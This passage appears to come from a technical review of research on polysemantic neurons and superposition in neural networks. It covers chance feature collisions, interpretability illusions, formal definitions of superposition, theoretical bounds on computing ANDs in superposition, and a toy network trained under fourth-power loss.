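Weights above the threshold $\lambda/\big(4(1-\|w_i\|^2)\big)$ grow and those below it shrink. As the direction gets closer to length 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one is left. The gaps between the surviving weights only widen, so the last weight belongs to the neuron that had the largest weight at the start. The number of nonzero weights falls roughly as $1/(\lambda t)^2$ with training time $t$, and reaches one when $t$ is around $1/\lambda$.

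Suppose two unrelated features, say dogs and aeroplanes, happen to start with their largest weight on the same neuron. If the two weights have the same sign, the interference term pushes them down until at least one reaches zero, and that feature has to move to another neuron. If they have opposite signs, $w_i\cdot w_j$ is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero, and nothing pushes the features apart. Training then ends with dogs at about $+1$ on the neuron and aeroplanes at about $-1$. The network reconstructs both as well as it would with separate neurons, and with the same penalty. Moving a little of one feature's weight to an idle neuron would raise the penalty, so the two features stay on the same neuron.

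Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have the same effect as the penalty. However, the noise has to be distributed differently along the neuron axes than along other directions. Gaussian noise of equal strength on every neuron has the same distribution after any rotation of the hidden space, so in this model it can't by itself align features with neurons.

### Counting the collisions

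By symmetry, two given features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability $1/m$, and the signs are opposite half of the time. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so the expected number of shared neurons is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac1{2m}\ \approx\ \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

With $n=256$ features and $m=1024$ neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features. About 32 of these pairs collide, and about 16 of those collisions have opposite signs. The network should therefore have about 16 polysemantic neurons, even though it has four neurons for every feature. Getting the expected number below one would take more than 16,000 neurons.

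The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons followed the predicted $n^2/m$ trend, and the constant $\tfrac14$ was fairly accurate. This matters because the derivation has a gap. The researchers analysed the race between weights with interference left out, and argued only informally that interference is too weak early in training to change the winner. (The formula also counts pairs, so three features that start on one neuron count as three collisions. This makes it rougher when $m$ is close to $n$.)

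Widening a layer is therefore a poor remedy for incidental polysemanticity. If neurons are polysemantic because the layer lacks room, $n$ neurons are enough to separate $n$ features, but chance collisions continue until the number of neurons, $m$, is of order $n^2$. But since nothing forces the features to share a neuron, a small change in training might separate them. The preliminary report suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of each copy, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training a bit longer, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. It reports no trial of this method.

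The result may depend on the unusual training data. One reader of the preliminary report pointed out that no two features ever occur together in the data, so they can share a neuron without hurting the network's performance. He expected the effect to shrink greatly, perhaps to zero, if features were active independently. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but thought that most unrelated features occur together too rarely to matter.

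The reader's prediction may be wrong, at least at the end of training. Suppose two on/off features share a neuron with opposite signs, and each is active with probability $p$. If one of them moves a small weight $\epsilon$ to an idle neuron, the expected squared error falls by about $2p^2\epsilon^2$ while the penalty rises by about $\lambda p\epsilon$. For small enough $\epsilon$, the penalty rises more than the error falls, so the shared neuron is still a local minimum. Co-occurrence would have to separate the features earlier, while their weights are still spread over many neurons, and it may well do so.

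A more serious limitation is the L1 penalty. Few modern networks use one on their activations, and the researchers acknowledged that it isn't the main reason features line up with neurons in practice. Without the penalty, their model has no preferred axes, so it is unclear whether calling a single neuron "polysemantic" means anything.

### Other ways to get mixed responses

Another source is rotation, as in the earlier example of two perpendicular features turned by 45 degrees. Their directions become

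$$w_1=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(1,1),\qquad w_2=\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(-1,1),$$

so the first neuron's activation is $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt2$ and the second's is $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt2$. The inner products $w_1\cdot h$ and $w_2\cdot h$ still return $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, list this misalignment as a source of polysemantic neurons even when features and neurons are equal in number.

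The rotation is harmless only where no nonlinearity acts on the neurons one at a time. If each of these two neurons had a ReLU, the inputs $(0,1)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ would both become $(0,0.71)$, and later layers could not distinguish them. The argument therefore applies best to parts of a network such as a transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its output. There, we should expect mixed neurons by default.

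Noise can also lead a network to spread features across neurons. In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) considered dropout, which switches off a random fraction $D$ of the neurons at each training step. If every neuron carries unique information, a layer with dropout loses a fraction $D$ of it, and only $(1-D)^N$ is left after $N$ layers. With $D=0.2$ and ten layers, that is 11 per cent. A redundant code, in which the surviving neurons can make up for the missing ones, can carry a fraction $1-D$ through all the layers, or 80 per cent in this example. In their experiments on an image network, more dropout made the variance of the activations fall off faster from one principal component to the next, which is a sign of redundancy.

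This falls well short of showing that noise makes neurons polysemantic. A network could protect itself from noise by copying each feature onto three neurons, each still responding to a single feature. Copying uses a lot of neurons, and a code that mixes features can protect them with fewer. So noise is probably a reason for mixing mainly when the layer is too narrow for copies, in which case a shortage of width would still be part of the explanation. Marshall and Kirchner also measured how variance was distributed across the whole layer, not what individual neurons responded to.

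Some mixed responses may come from how researchers look at neurons. Researchers usually collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for something those inputs have in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested this method on BERT, a language model from Google. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model, took the ten that scored highest on a neuron in the final layer, and asked two annotators whether the ten shared a pattern. Their controls were random directions in the same layer and random sets of ten sentences.

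| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. The patterns also changed with the dataset. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset, reports of dated historical events in another, and descriptions of characters taking documents or a walkie-talkie from a briefcase or pocket in a third, drawn from novels. The annotated neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

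Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to how the data is distributed. Similar sentences form clusters in activation space, so the extreme points in almost any direction tend to come from one cluster and resemble one another. Different datasets occupy different regions, so the extreme cluster changes with the dataset. A neuron can therefore seem to represent one concept, or three, even if the network doesn't encode any of them along that neuron's direction. The samples were small and came from a layer that summarises whole sentences, but the result is a good reason to check any claim about neurons against random directions.

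Similar confusions appear in more recent work. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) concerns neurons that respond to a word form, such as "bank", whatever its meaning. Such a neuron seems to respond to both rivers and finance, but it may only detect the word. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports that GPT-2's most salient neurons for favourable and unfavourable reviews in a film-review dataset overlap by more than 60 per cent, and treats this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But the two kinds of review have much in common, and a neuron that responds to talk of films would be salient for both.

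### Defining superposition by directions

If polysemantic neurons have all these causes, superposition needs a definition that doesn't mention neurons. People had already distinguished superposition from polysemanticity informally. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by Neel Nanda in which superposition implies polysemanticity but not the reverse, and its author had noticed that many researchers and grant-makers treated the two as the same thing.

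Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, a study of correlated features, supplied a formal version. Fix a tolerance $\varepsilon$. A set $F$ of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

1. Interference: for every feature $i$ in $F$ there is another feature $j$ in $F$ with $w_i\cdot w_j\ne0$.
2. Recoverability: there is a single decoder whose estimates $\hat x_i$ satisfy
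$$1-\frac{\mathbb E[(x_i-\hat x_i)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(x_i)}\ \ge\ 1-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } i \text{ in } F.$$

The pair at 45 degrees meets the second condition perfectly but fails the first, because its directions are perpendicular, so it is not in superposition even though its neurons look mixed. Overlapping directions, however, always produce some neuron that responds to both features, because if $w_i\cdot w_j\ne0$, at least one neuron must have a nonzero weight for both.

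In a collision, where dogs and aeroplanes share a neuron with opposite signs, their directions have an inner product of about $-1$. A ReLU decoder can still recover both exactly on training data where only one feature is active at a time, so the pair passes both tests. If the features can occur together, the result depends on $p$ and the tolerance $\varepsilon$. For two independent on/off features and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the decoder is accurate enough only if each feature is active less than about one time in eleven.

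Prieto and colleagues state their definition for layers with fewer dimensions than features, so it doesn't strictly apply to Lecomte and colleagues' network. But the two conditions alone don't exclude incidental collisions. Shi and colleagues, who adopted the definition, point out that a set of features no larger than the layer's width $m$ can meet both. They therefore added the packing degree, which is the size of the largest set that meets both conditions, divided by $m$. A packing degree above 1 means the layer holds more readable features than it has dimensions.

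In the example with 256 features and 1,024 neurons, the 16 shared neurons hold 32 overlapping features, so the packing degree is about 0.03. The divisor has to be the width available, not the number of dimensions in use. The 256 features in this network occupy only 240 dimensions, and someone who divided by 240 would wrongly conclude that the layer was full. (Feature capacity gives the same warning. The capacities add up to 240 in a layer with room for 1,024.)

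### Is lack of width still the likely cause in language models?

Lecomte and colleagues presented their account as a second origin of polysemanticity that can operate alongside the first. The first still looks plausible for large language models, because the names, places, topics and grammatical patterns in ordinary text very probably outnumber the neurons in any one layer. If a layer represents that many features, some of its neurons have to be polysemantic whatever the starting weights were.

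The collision mechanism also doesn't easily explain the kind of polysemantic neuron that first worried people. In Lecomte and colleagues' model, a neuron ends up with at most two features, one positive and one negative. But in 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues reported a neuron in an image classifier that responded positively to two types of animal face and to car bodies. A ReLU at the output cannot separate features that raise the same neuron's activation. The preliminary report also proposes that two features might safely share a neuron if they never occur in the same context and the network can use the context to tell them apart. This might explain such neurons, but the experiments didn't test it.

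There is less direct evidence from language models. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* summarises work from 2023 by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, who found that early layers represent many features in superposition while middle layers have neurons dedicated to high-level features. A shortage of width could explain this difference if early layers have to represent far more features, such as the many word combinations that occur in text. But the finding doesn't rule out features sharing neurons by chance in either the early or the middle layers.

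Training copies of a small network with known features at different widths could separate the causes. Polysemanticity caused by a shortage of width should disappear by about the point where the number of neurons $m$ equals the number of features $n$, whereas the number of chance collisions should fall only as $1/m$. With 256 features and 256 neurons, there should be almost no shared neurons if the cause is a shortage of width, and about 64 if it is chance. Large models are harder to test this way, since a wider network may store more features and still have no spare room. The duplication remedy doesn't cleanly separate the causes either, because the extra neuron relieves a shortage of width as well as undoing a chance collision.

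The packing degree is a more decisive measurement, because if a single decoder can read more than $m$ features from a layer, chance collisions can't be the whole explanation. Prieto and colleagues could measure it in an autoencoder trained on word lists from Wikipedia, where the features are known to be words. With 800 dimensions, 4,595 words (nearly six per dimension) passed a lenient version of the recoverability test, which required the decoder to explain half of each word's variance. Real word statistics can therefore lead a small network to pack features this densely, though a language model has different tasks and we have no list of its features.

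Researchers usually try to obtain such a list with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to describe activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. These directions (called latents) can outnumber the dimensions, but the researcher chooses how many there are, so their number is weak evidence of how many features the original network represents. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that latents come to mix several features when those features often occur together, even without a positive correlation between them. It also argues that a single feature may split across several latents, even in narrow autoencoders. A count of latents can therefore be too high or too low. To count features convincingly, researchers would need to define them independently of the autoencoder, find more of them than the layer has neurons,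 and test whether one decoder can read them all on new text.

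## 2024 to 2026: computing with overlapping features

A network layer stores features and computes new ones from those it receives. A network might be able to store overlapping features without being able to compute with them. In 2022, the only evidence from trained networks about computing with overlapping features was the absolute-value experiment. Two groups of theorists took up the question in 2024, and from 2025 researchers debated in a series of papers whether a particular small network had learned to do this.

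### Absolute values on 40 neurons

Elhage and colleagues kept the sparse inputs of their toy model but let active features take values between $-1$ and $1$, and the target for feature $i$ was $|x_i|$. The network had one hidden layer and separate weights for encoding and decoding:

$$h=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x),\qquad y'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2h+b).$$

Since $|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, computing a feature's absolute value takes two neurons if it shares none with other features. A network trained with three features and six neurons gave each feature its own pair. The main experiment had $n=100$ features of declining importance and $m=40$ neurons, enough to compute 20 features separately. Each neuron responded to one feature when the features were dense, but when they were sparse enough, the network used neurons that responded to several features to approximate the absolute values of more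 features than it had neurons.

At intermediate sparsity, the neurons that represented the most important features tended to stay monosemantic, while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one large input weight and several small ones. Nearly all of their strongest activations came from one main feature, and their weaker activations came from a mixture, so anyone who looked only at the strongest activations would think each of these neurons represented a single feature.

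Elhage and colleagues traced the weights of one network whose features shared only a few neurons, and found what they called asymmetric superposition. For example, a neuron might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-\tfrac12x_2)$, with output weights of $\tfrac12$ to feature 1 and 2 to feature 2. If $x_2=-1$ and nothing else is active, the neuron's activation is $\tfrac12$, which adds the correct 1 to the output for feature 2 and an error of only $\tfrac14$ to the output for feature 1. If $x_1=1$ alone, the activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to feature 1 but an error of 4 to feature 2.

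So nearly all the interference falls on feature 2. Another neuron corrects this by responding to positive $x_1$ and pushing the output for feature 2 down. For example, a weight of $-5$ would turn the spurious 4 into $-1$, which the output ReLU sets to zero. But the network may then miss feature 2 when both features are active.

The experiment could not measure how much extra computation the overlap made possible. Elhage and colleagues produced more overlap by making the features rarer, which changes the task, so the losses aren't comparable. Also, only the hidden layer was narrow. Every input and output had its own coordinate, whereas a layer in the middle of a deep network would have to both receive and produce overlapping features.

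### What counts as computing a feature

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, replaced absolute values with logic. Their features are on or off, with at most $k$ of $n$ on at once, and the new features are ANDs: $x_a\wedge x_b$ is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute one AND, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_a+x_b-1)=x_a\wedge x_b.$$

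Computing the AND of every pair this way takes $n(n-1)/2$ neurons, or 499,500 for a thousand inputs.

By their definition, a layer has computed a feature if some linear readout of its activations is within $\varepsilon$ of the feature's true value on every permitted input. Storing the input features is not enough when $\varepsilon$ is small. For example, the best linear approximation to the AND of $x_a$ and $x_b$ is $\tfrac12x_a+\tfrac12x_b-\tfrac14$, which is off by $\tfrac14$ on all four combinations of the two inputs.

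A weaker definition would ask only that some plane separates the activations with the feature on from those with it off. Hänni and colleagues reject this because activations may lie arbitrarily close to the plane. Their example has two features on a square, "$x_1$ is positive" and "$x_2$ is positive", and they claim that no ReLU layer makes the AND of the two separable. The example doesn't support this, since $\min(x_1,x_2)$ is positive exactly when both coordinates are, and three neurons can compute it:

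$$\min(x_1,x_2)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2).$$

Still, their reason for wanting the stronger definition is sound. Later layers need values near 0 or 1, but no layer can turn these two features into an output that is near 1 when both are on and near 0 everywhere else, because the output would have to jump at the boundary.

### Every pair at once

The paper's central construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the inputs, with weight 1, and gives it a bias of $-1$. The neuron's activation is the number of its inputs that are on, minus one, or zero if none are on. Averaging the activations of all neurons connected to both $a$ and $b$ gives a readout of $x_a\wedge x_b$.

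An example with eight inputs shows how this works, using carefully chosen subsets instead of random ones. The inputs are the numbers 0 to 7, written in binary. There are 14 sets of four inputs with an even number of 1s in each binary position, and each set has its own neuron. Every pair of inputs shares exactly three neurons. For example, inputs 0 and 1 share the neurons for $\{0,1,2,3\}$, $\{0,1,4,5\}$ and $\{0,1,6,7\}$, and each of the other six inputs appears in exactly one of these sets.

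Suppose at most two inputs are on. The readout for $x_0\wedge x_1$ is then:

- 1 if inputs 0 and 1 are on, because all three neurons have activation 1;
- $\tfrac13$ if one of them is on together with some other input, because only one of the three neurons is connected to both;
- $\tfrac13$ or 0 if two other inputs are on, depending on whether they belong to the same one of the three neurons;
- 0 if fewer than two inputs are on.

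A threshold of $\tfrac12$ gives the right answer every time, so 14 neurons compute all 28 ANDs. Subtracting a constant $\tfrac16$ from the readout leaves an error of at most $\tfrac16$, smaller than the $\tfrac14$ achievable without the ReLU.

More active inputs bring more interference. If inputs 0, 2 and 4 are on, the readout for $x_0\wedge x_1$ rises to $\tfrac23$ although input 1 is off. A threshold of 0.8 would still work for up to three active inputs. With four, the readout for a false AND can reach 1, the same value as for a true one, so no threshold can separate them.

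Larger layers reduce the error by making the connections sparser. Hänni and colleagues connect each input to each neuron with probability $q=\log^2n/\sqrt m$. Two inputs then share about $q^2m=\log^4n$ neurons, and any third input is connected to only a fraction $q$ of those. The interference from one stray input is therefore about $q$, which shrinks as the layer widens. For a fixed $k$, they conclude that

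$$m\ \sim\ \frac{\log^8 n}{\varepsilon^2}$$

neurons are enough to make every pairwise AND readable.

This is far below $n^2/2$ only when $n$ is very large. Shi and colleagues point out that $\log_2^8n$ is about $2.5\times10^{10}$ for a million features, even before dividing by $\varepsilon^2$. One neuron per pair would take $5\times10^{11}$ neurons. For a thousand features, the formula gives about 100 million neurons, some 200 times as many as one per pair. The formula describes only how the width grows, and good designs can save neurons at much smaller sizes, as the case with eight inputs shows.

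The paper gives several widths for inputs that already overlap, including $n^{2/3}$, up to logarithms, in the abstract and $\sqrt n/\varepsilon^2$ in the theorem. A rough calculation suggests where the $n^{2/3}$ comes from. If an earlier layer has stored the inputs along random directions, each neuron adds up readouts of about $qn$ inputs, each with a random error of about $\sqrt{k/m}$, so the total error is about $\sqrt{qnk/m}$. With $q$ near $1/\sqrt m$, this error is small only if $m^{3/2}$ is well above $nk$, so the width $m$ must be at least of order $n^{2/3}$.

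But the theorem lets the designer choose the encoding, and then even $\sqrt n$ is more than necessary. The designer can store each input as a vector with a 1 for every neuron it should connect to and a 0 for the rest. The layer then only has to subtract 1 and apply the ReLU, and the bound for non-overlapping inputs applies unchanged. So for a single layer, reading overlapping inputs is less of an obstacle than producing outputs that the next layer can use.

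### Random layers compute ANDs too

Hänni and colleagues also proved that the weights don't have to be designed, since a sufficiently wide layer with random Gaussian weights and no biases makes every pairwise AND readable. The readout for the AND of $a$ and $b$ adds the activations of neurons whose weights from $a$ and $b$ have the same sign, and subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs.

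For example, suppose the weights are standard Gaussian. If only $a$ is on, the average activation is 0.40 in both groups, so the difference is zero. If both are on, the two contributions reinforce each other in one group and partly cancel in the other. The averages are then 0.80 and 0.33, and dividing their difference by 0.47 gives an AND.

Even a random layer makes a huge number of combinations of concepts readable to a probe, a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations, and the network may use none of them. This complicates the common practice of treating a probe's success as a sign that the network represents a concept. Hänni and colleagues suggest that the same effect explains Samuel Marks's 2024 finding that probes could read arbitrary exclusive-ors of concepts (one or the other but not both) from language models. To show that a network uses a combination, researchers have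 to intervene on that combination and see whether later layers respond.

### Keeping errors from growing

Each layer of a deep network works on the slightly inaccurate output of the previous layer, so errors may grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore put an error-correction layer after each layer that computes ANDs.

If every feature had its own neurons, correction would be easy. The function

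$$\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-\tfrac12)-\mathrm{ReLU}(2z-\tfrac32)$$

sends every value below $\tfrac14$ to 0 and every value above $\tfrac34$ to 1. With fewer neurons than features, each neuron has to round a mixture of several features, and the mixtures must be sparse enough that two active features seldom meet in one. The error-correction lemma says that a layer of width $m$ can clean up about $m^{3/2}$ features this way, provided the errors start at no more than about $1/\sqrt m$.

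The resulting theorem covers whole Boolean circuits of width $n$, meaning that each layer has $n$ values. If at most $k$ of them are on at any layer, a network of width about $n^{2/3}k^2$, again ignoring logarithms, and twice the circuit's depth can imitate the circuit on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is a sketch with draft supporting material, so this result is less secure than the single-layer ones.

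There is a little evidence of something similar in a real network. In 2023 Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel, who also worked on the circuit theorem, found plateaus around the activation vectors of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Within a plateau, small changes to the activations hardly affect the output, as expected if later layers remove errors. Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence, and a network could have plateaus for other reasons.

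### Counting parameters

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, gave an upper limit on how many new features a layer can compute, but for a different task. Given an ordered list of $n'$ pairs of inputs, the network must output the ANDs of those pairs in that order. The architecture is the same for every list, and only its parameters change. They also considered permutations, where the network only has to put its inputs in a given order.

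The lower bound comes from counting. Fix $n'$ different pairs. They can be listed in $n'!$ orders, and each order requires the network to compute a different function. Different functions need different parameters, so for almost all of these orders the parameters must take up at least

$$\log_2(n'!)\ \approx\ n'\log_2n'$$

bits. This holds for any activation function, and indeed for any device whose behaviour depends on a string of parameters.

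To turn bits into neurons, suppose the network has a fixed number of $m\times m$ weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight. It then has on the order of $m^2$ bits, which gives

$$m\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{n'\log n'},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n'\ \lesssim\ \frac{m^2}{\log m}.$$

A million outputs require about 18.5 million bits of parameters. A single matrix with eight bits per weight holds that many at a width of about 1,520.

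The bound also holds for networks with a fixed error rate below one half. To show this, Adler and Shavit select orders that differ on many inputs, like the codewords of an error-correcting code, so that the intended order can still be identified from a network with some wrong outputs. They measure errors only on inputs that turn on one of the listed pairs. On most other inputs with two active features, every listed AND is 0, so counting them would make a network that always outputs zeros look nearly perfect.

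Storing features takes much less width than computing them. With a fixed number of active features, the compressed-sensing bound requires only a width of order $\log n$, so storage capacity can grow exponentially with $m$. (The recovery theorems of 2026 give more detail on how this depends on the decoder and on $k$.) Storing a feature requires only a direction that differs enough from the others, but computing one also requires weights that specify which inputs it depends on and where its output goes, and a layer has only $m^2$ weights.

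Adler and Shavit conclude that the number of parameters is a good guide to how many features a network computes. Hänni and colleagues had guessed a similar number, about $m^2$, and suggested that researchers give their sparse autoencoders about that many latents. Neither argument bounds the number of features in a particular language model, because a trained model computes one function, and a single function may have a short description even if it has many outputs.

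Adler and Shavit sketch a way to extend the bound. If training on differently shuffled versions of a text always led to substantially different functions, the architecture would need enough parameters to distinguish the shufflings. They haven't proved that training has this effect, and even then the result would be about what the architecture can learn, not about a finished model.

### A construction that nearly meets the bound

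They also built networks that compute any list of ANDs exactly when at most two inputs are active. These networks have a constant number of layers and width of order $\sqrt{n'}\log n'$, which is within a factor of $\sqrt{\log n'}$ of the lower bound.

Inputs use a sparse binary code, in which each feature has 1s at a few random positions. Averaging over a feature's positions recovers its value with a small error. The main idea is to give each AND on the list its own random set of neurons, which Adler and Shavit call an output channel. The network sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. With a bias of $-1$, the neurons have activation 1 if both inputs are on and 0 if only one is.

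The channels overlap, which adds noise. The network averages over each channel, writes the results in a fresh binary code, and sets values below $\tfrac12$ to zero. The intermediate matrices have a row or column for every feature, but the designer multiplies them together in advance, so the finished network contains only $m\times m$ matrices. Because its output is exact, any number of these networks can run in sequence without accumulating error.

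Output channels work badly for an input that appears in many pairs, because it would have to activate many channels. Adler and Shavit therefore treat inputs that appear in more than $n'^{1/4}$ pairs separately. For pairs of these inputs, they use a method closer to that of Hänni and colleagues, which gives each input one reusable code and computes the AND of two inputs where their codes overlap. Pairs of one frequent and one infrequent input need a third method.

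All of this depends on sparsity. With $k$ active inputs, the construction's width grows by a factor of about $k2^k\log n$. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams pointed out to Adler and Shavit that, without any limit on $k$, a single layer that computed such lists with even slightly fewer neurons than outputs would refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture. This widely believed conjecture is, roughly, that no algorithm can find two perpendicular vectors in a large collection of 0/1 vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

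### Why the widths don't conflict

Hänni and colleagues compute $n'=n(n-1)/2$ ANDs with a width that grows only as a power of $\log n$. Adler and Shavit say that computing $n'$ ANDs requires a width of at least $\sqrt{n'\log n'}$. Both results can be true because the tasks differ.

Computing all pairs of inputs is a single fixed task, so the network needs no parameters to specify which pairs to compute. The lower bound applies to a network that must be able to handle any list of pairs in any order. If the order doesn't matter, the number of bits drops to about $n'\log_2\frac{n(n-1)}{2n'}$, which is zero when the list contains every pair.

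The two papers also count different parts of the network. Hänni and colleagues leave each AND spread over many neurons and supply a readout vector for it, but they don't count these vectors as part of the width. If their layer were used to output the ANDs in a given order, each at its own output, the readout would be a matrix with $n'\times m$ entries. A width of order $\log n'$ would be enough for this matrix to hold the required $n'\log n'$ bits, so the bound on parameters still holds. Only the step from parameters to neurons fails, because it assumes that every matrix is $m\times m$.

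Shi and colleagues point out that any readout with an error below $\tfrac12$ becomes exact after thresholding, so the accuracy of the outputs doesn't explain the difference.

It is fairer to compare the two constructions for deep networks, where both inputs and outputs overlap. With $n$ input features, $k$ of them active, and as many outputs as inputs, Hänni and colleagues need a width of about $n^{2/3}k^2$ and Adler and Shavit need about $\sqrt n\,k2^k$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Both are upper bounds, so they can't contradict each other. For a million features, Adler and Shavit's construction is narrower with up to about five active features, and Hänni and colleagues' is narrower with more, though the omitted constants could easily move the crossing point.

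### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

These results show that suitable weights exist, but gradient descent might never find them. In 2025 Dan Braun and colleagues trained a network to output $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of $n=100$ sparse signed features using only $m=50$ hidden neurons. The obvious solution gives 50 features a neuron each and ignores the other 50. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

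Two details of the design turned out to matter. The network stored its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a 1,000-dimensional space, and it had a residual connection, a path that carries the input past the hidden layer and adds it to the output. Later in 2025 Bhagat and colleagues showed that, with these two parts, the task was equivalent to training a plain network on the target

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx.$$

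The matrix $M$ contains the small overlaps between the random directions, so the hidden layer was also learning to fit a linear mixture of the inputs, a task unrelated to computing 100 ReLUs.

Shi and colleagues then varied the mixing matrix $M$ directly. With $M=0$, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared, even when they took a network trained with mixing and trained it further without it. The advantage was greatest when the scale of the mixing was near 0.03, about the typical overlap between random directions in 1,000 dimensions ($1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.032$). The learned weights also lay mostly in the directions of $M$'s 50 leading eigenvectors. Shi and colleagues note that the loss curves come from single runs without error bars, and that a solution built by hand from $M$ reproduced the curves' general shape but not the full improvement in loss. The exact mechanism therefore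 remains unknown, but the loss advantage no longer supports the original claim.

In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim returned to the problem in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Heimersheim is a co-author of all three papers. They removed the residual connection, which sets $M$ to zero, and made each feature active with probability $p=0.02$. When they trained the network on the usual squared error, it still learned half the features perfectly and did not learn the rest. When they used the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

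### Why the exponent matters

A short calculation shows why squared error favours the obvious solution. Record the network's output when feature $i$ alone has the value 1, and make this the $i$-th column of a $100\times100$ table. A perfect network would give the identity matrix. But every column is a combination of the decoder's 50 columns, so the table has rank at most 50, and the squared differences between a rank-50 table and the identity add up to at least $100-50=50$. Ignoring half the features gives exactly 50. On inputs with one positive feature, then, no way of sharing neurons can have a lower squared error. (About a quarter of the inputs in the experiment have two or more positive features.)

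The fourth power changes the comparison because it penalises one large error far more than many small ones. One error of 1 and sixteen errors of $\tfrac14$ have the same sum of squares, but the single error gives a fourth-power loss sixteen times as large. A network that spreads its errors over all the features can therefore have the lower loss.

How small can the errors be? Scale the decoder so that each feature, when active alone, is read at its true value. Some of the signal then leaks into the other outputs, and the rank argument behind the Welch bound puts a floor under the average squared leak of any linear readout:

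$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}\ \approx\ 0.0101\quad\text{for } n=100,\ m=50.$$

The network can trade this leakage against accuracy by reading every feature at a fraction $g$ of its strength. If all leaks were equal in size and at the floor, the fourth-power error for one active feature would be

$$(1-g)^4+99\,(0.0101)^2g^4,$$

which is smallest at $g\approx0.82$. The trained network does read active features too low, and Shi and colleagues give its average slope as about 0.81. The close match may be partly luck, since the actual leaks are uneven. The same calculation predicts a loss some 90 times lower than that of the obvious solution, while the trained network's is 28 times lower.

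Reaching the floor would not show that a network had found a clever arrangement, however, because a random Gaussian encoder of this size already comes within about 4 per cent of it on average. For a decoder based on the pseudoinverse (the matrix that comes closest to undoing the encoder), the squared leaks into output $i$ add up to $1/P_{ii}-1$, where $P_{ii}$ is the alternative capacity from the appendix of the October 2022 capacity paper. These capacities add up to $m$, so the total leakage is lowest when every feature has the same capacity. A network that drops features is far from the floor, because a dropped feature has $P_{ii}=0$ and scaling cannot recover it.

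### A sparse binary code

The weights of the fourth-power network are simple enough to describe almost completely. The encoder has two kinds of entry, large positive ones around 0.34 and slightly negative ones around $-0.02$. The large entries make a set of 5 to 7 neurons respond to each feature. This set is the feature's codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The decoder is very nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, with a cosine similarity of 0.996.

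Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested whether the codewords identify the features by moving the hidden activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. The decoder's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair of features whose codewords had equal length. They also replaced the trained decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse, which raised the loss by only 15 per cent.

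They then rebuilt the whole network from a list of codewords and three numbers: the value of the large entries, the value of the small entries, and the scale of the decoder.

| Network | Fourth-power loss, relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords, balanced and with small overlaps | 1.12 |
| Random codewords with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
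| Random codewords | 1.90 |
| Half the features exact, the rest ignored | 28 |
| Random network | 56 |

The designed and random codewords in the table use five neurons per feature. "Balanced" means that every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. A code designed this way does as well as the one the network learned, so which neurons each codeword uses hardly matters as long as the codewords overlap little.

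Fourth powers exaggerate the differences, so a loss 28 times higher corresponds to errors only about 2.3 times larger, since $2.3^4\approx28$. The errors on individual features are better evidence of sharing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim divided the standard deviation of the per-feature errors by their mean. This ratio was 0.999 under squared error, as one would expect if half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was below 0.05 for every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8. With 50 neurons and 100 features, the network can't handle all the features so evenly without sharing neurons.

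The large entries vary in size for reasons that are only partly understood, and forcing them to be equal makes the network worse. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller entries, which accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But the entries vary nearly as much in a designed code where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords, so the variation must also have another cause.

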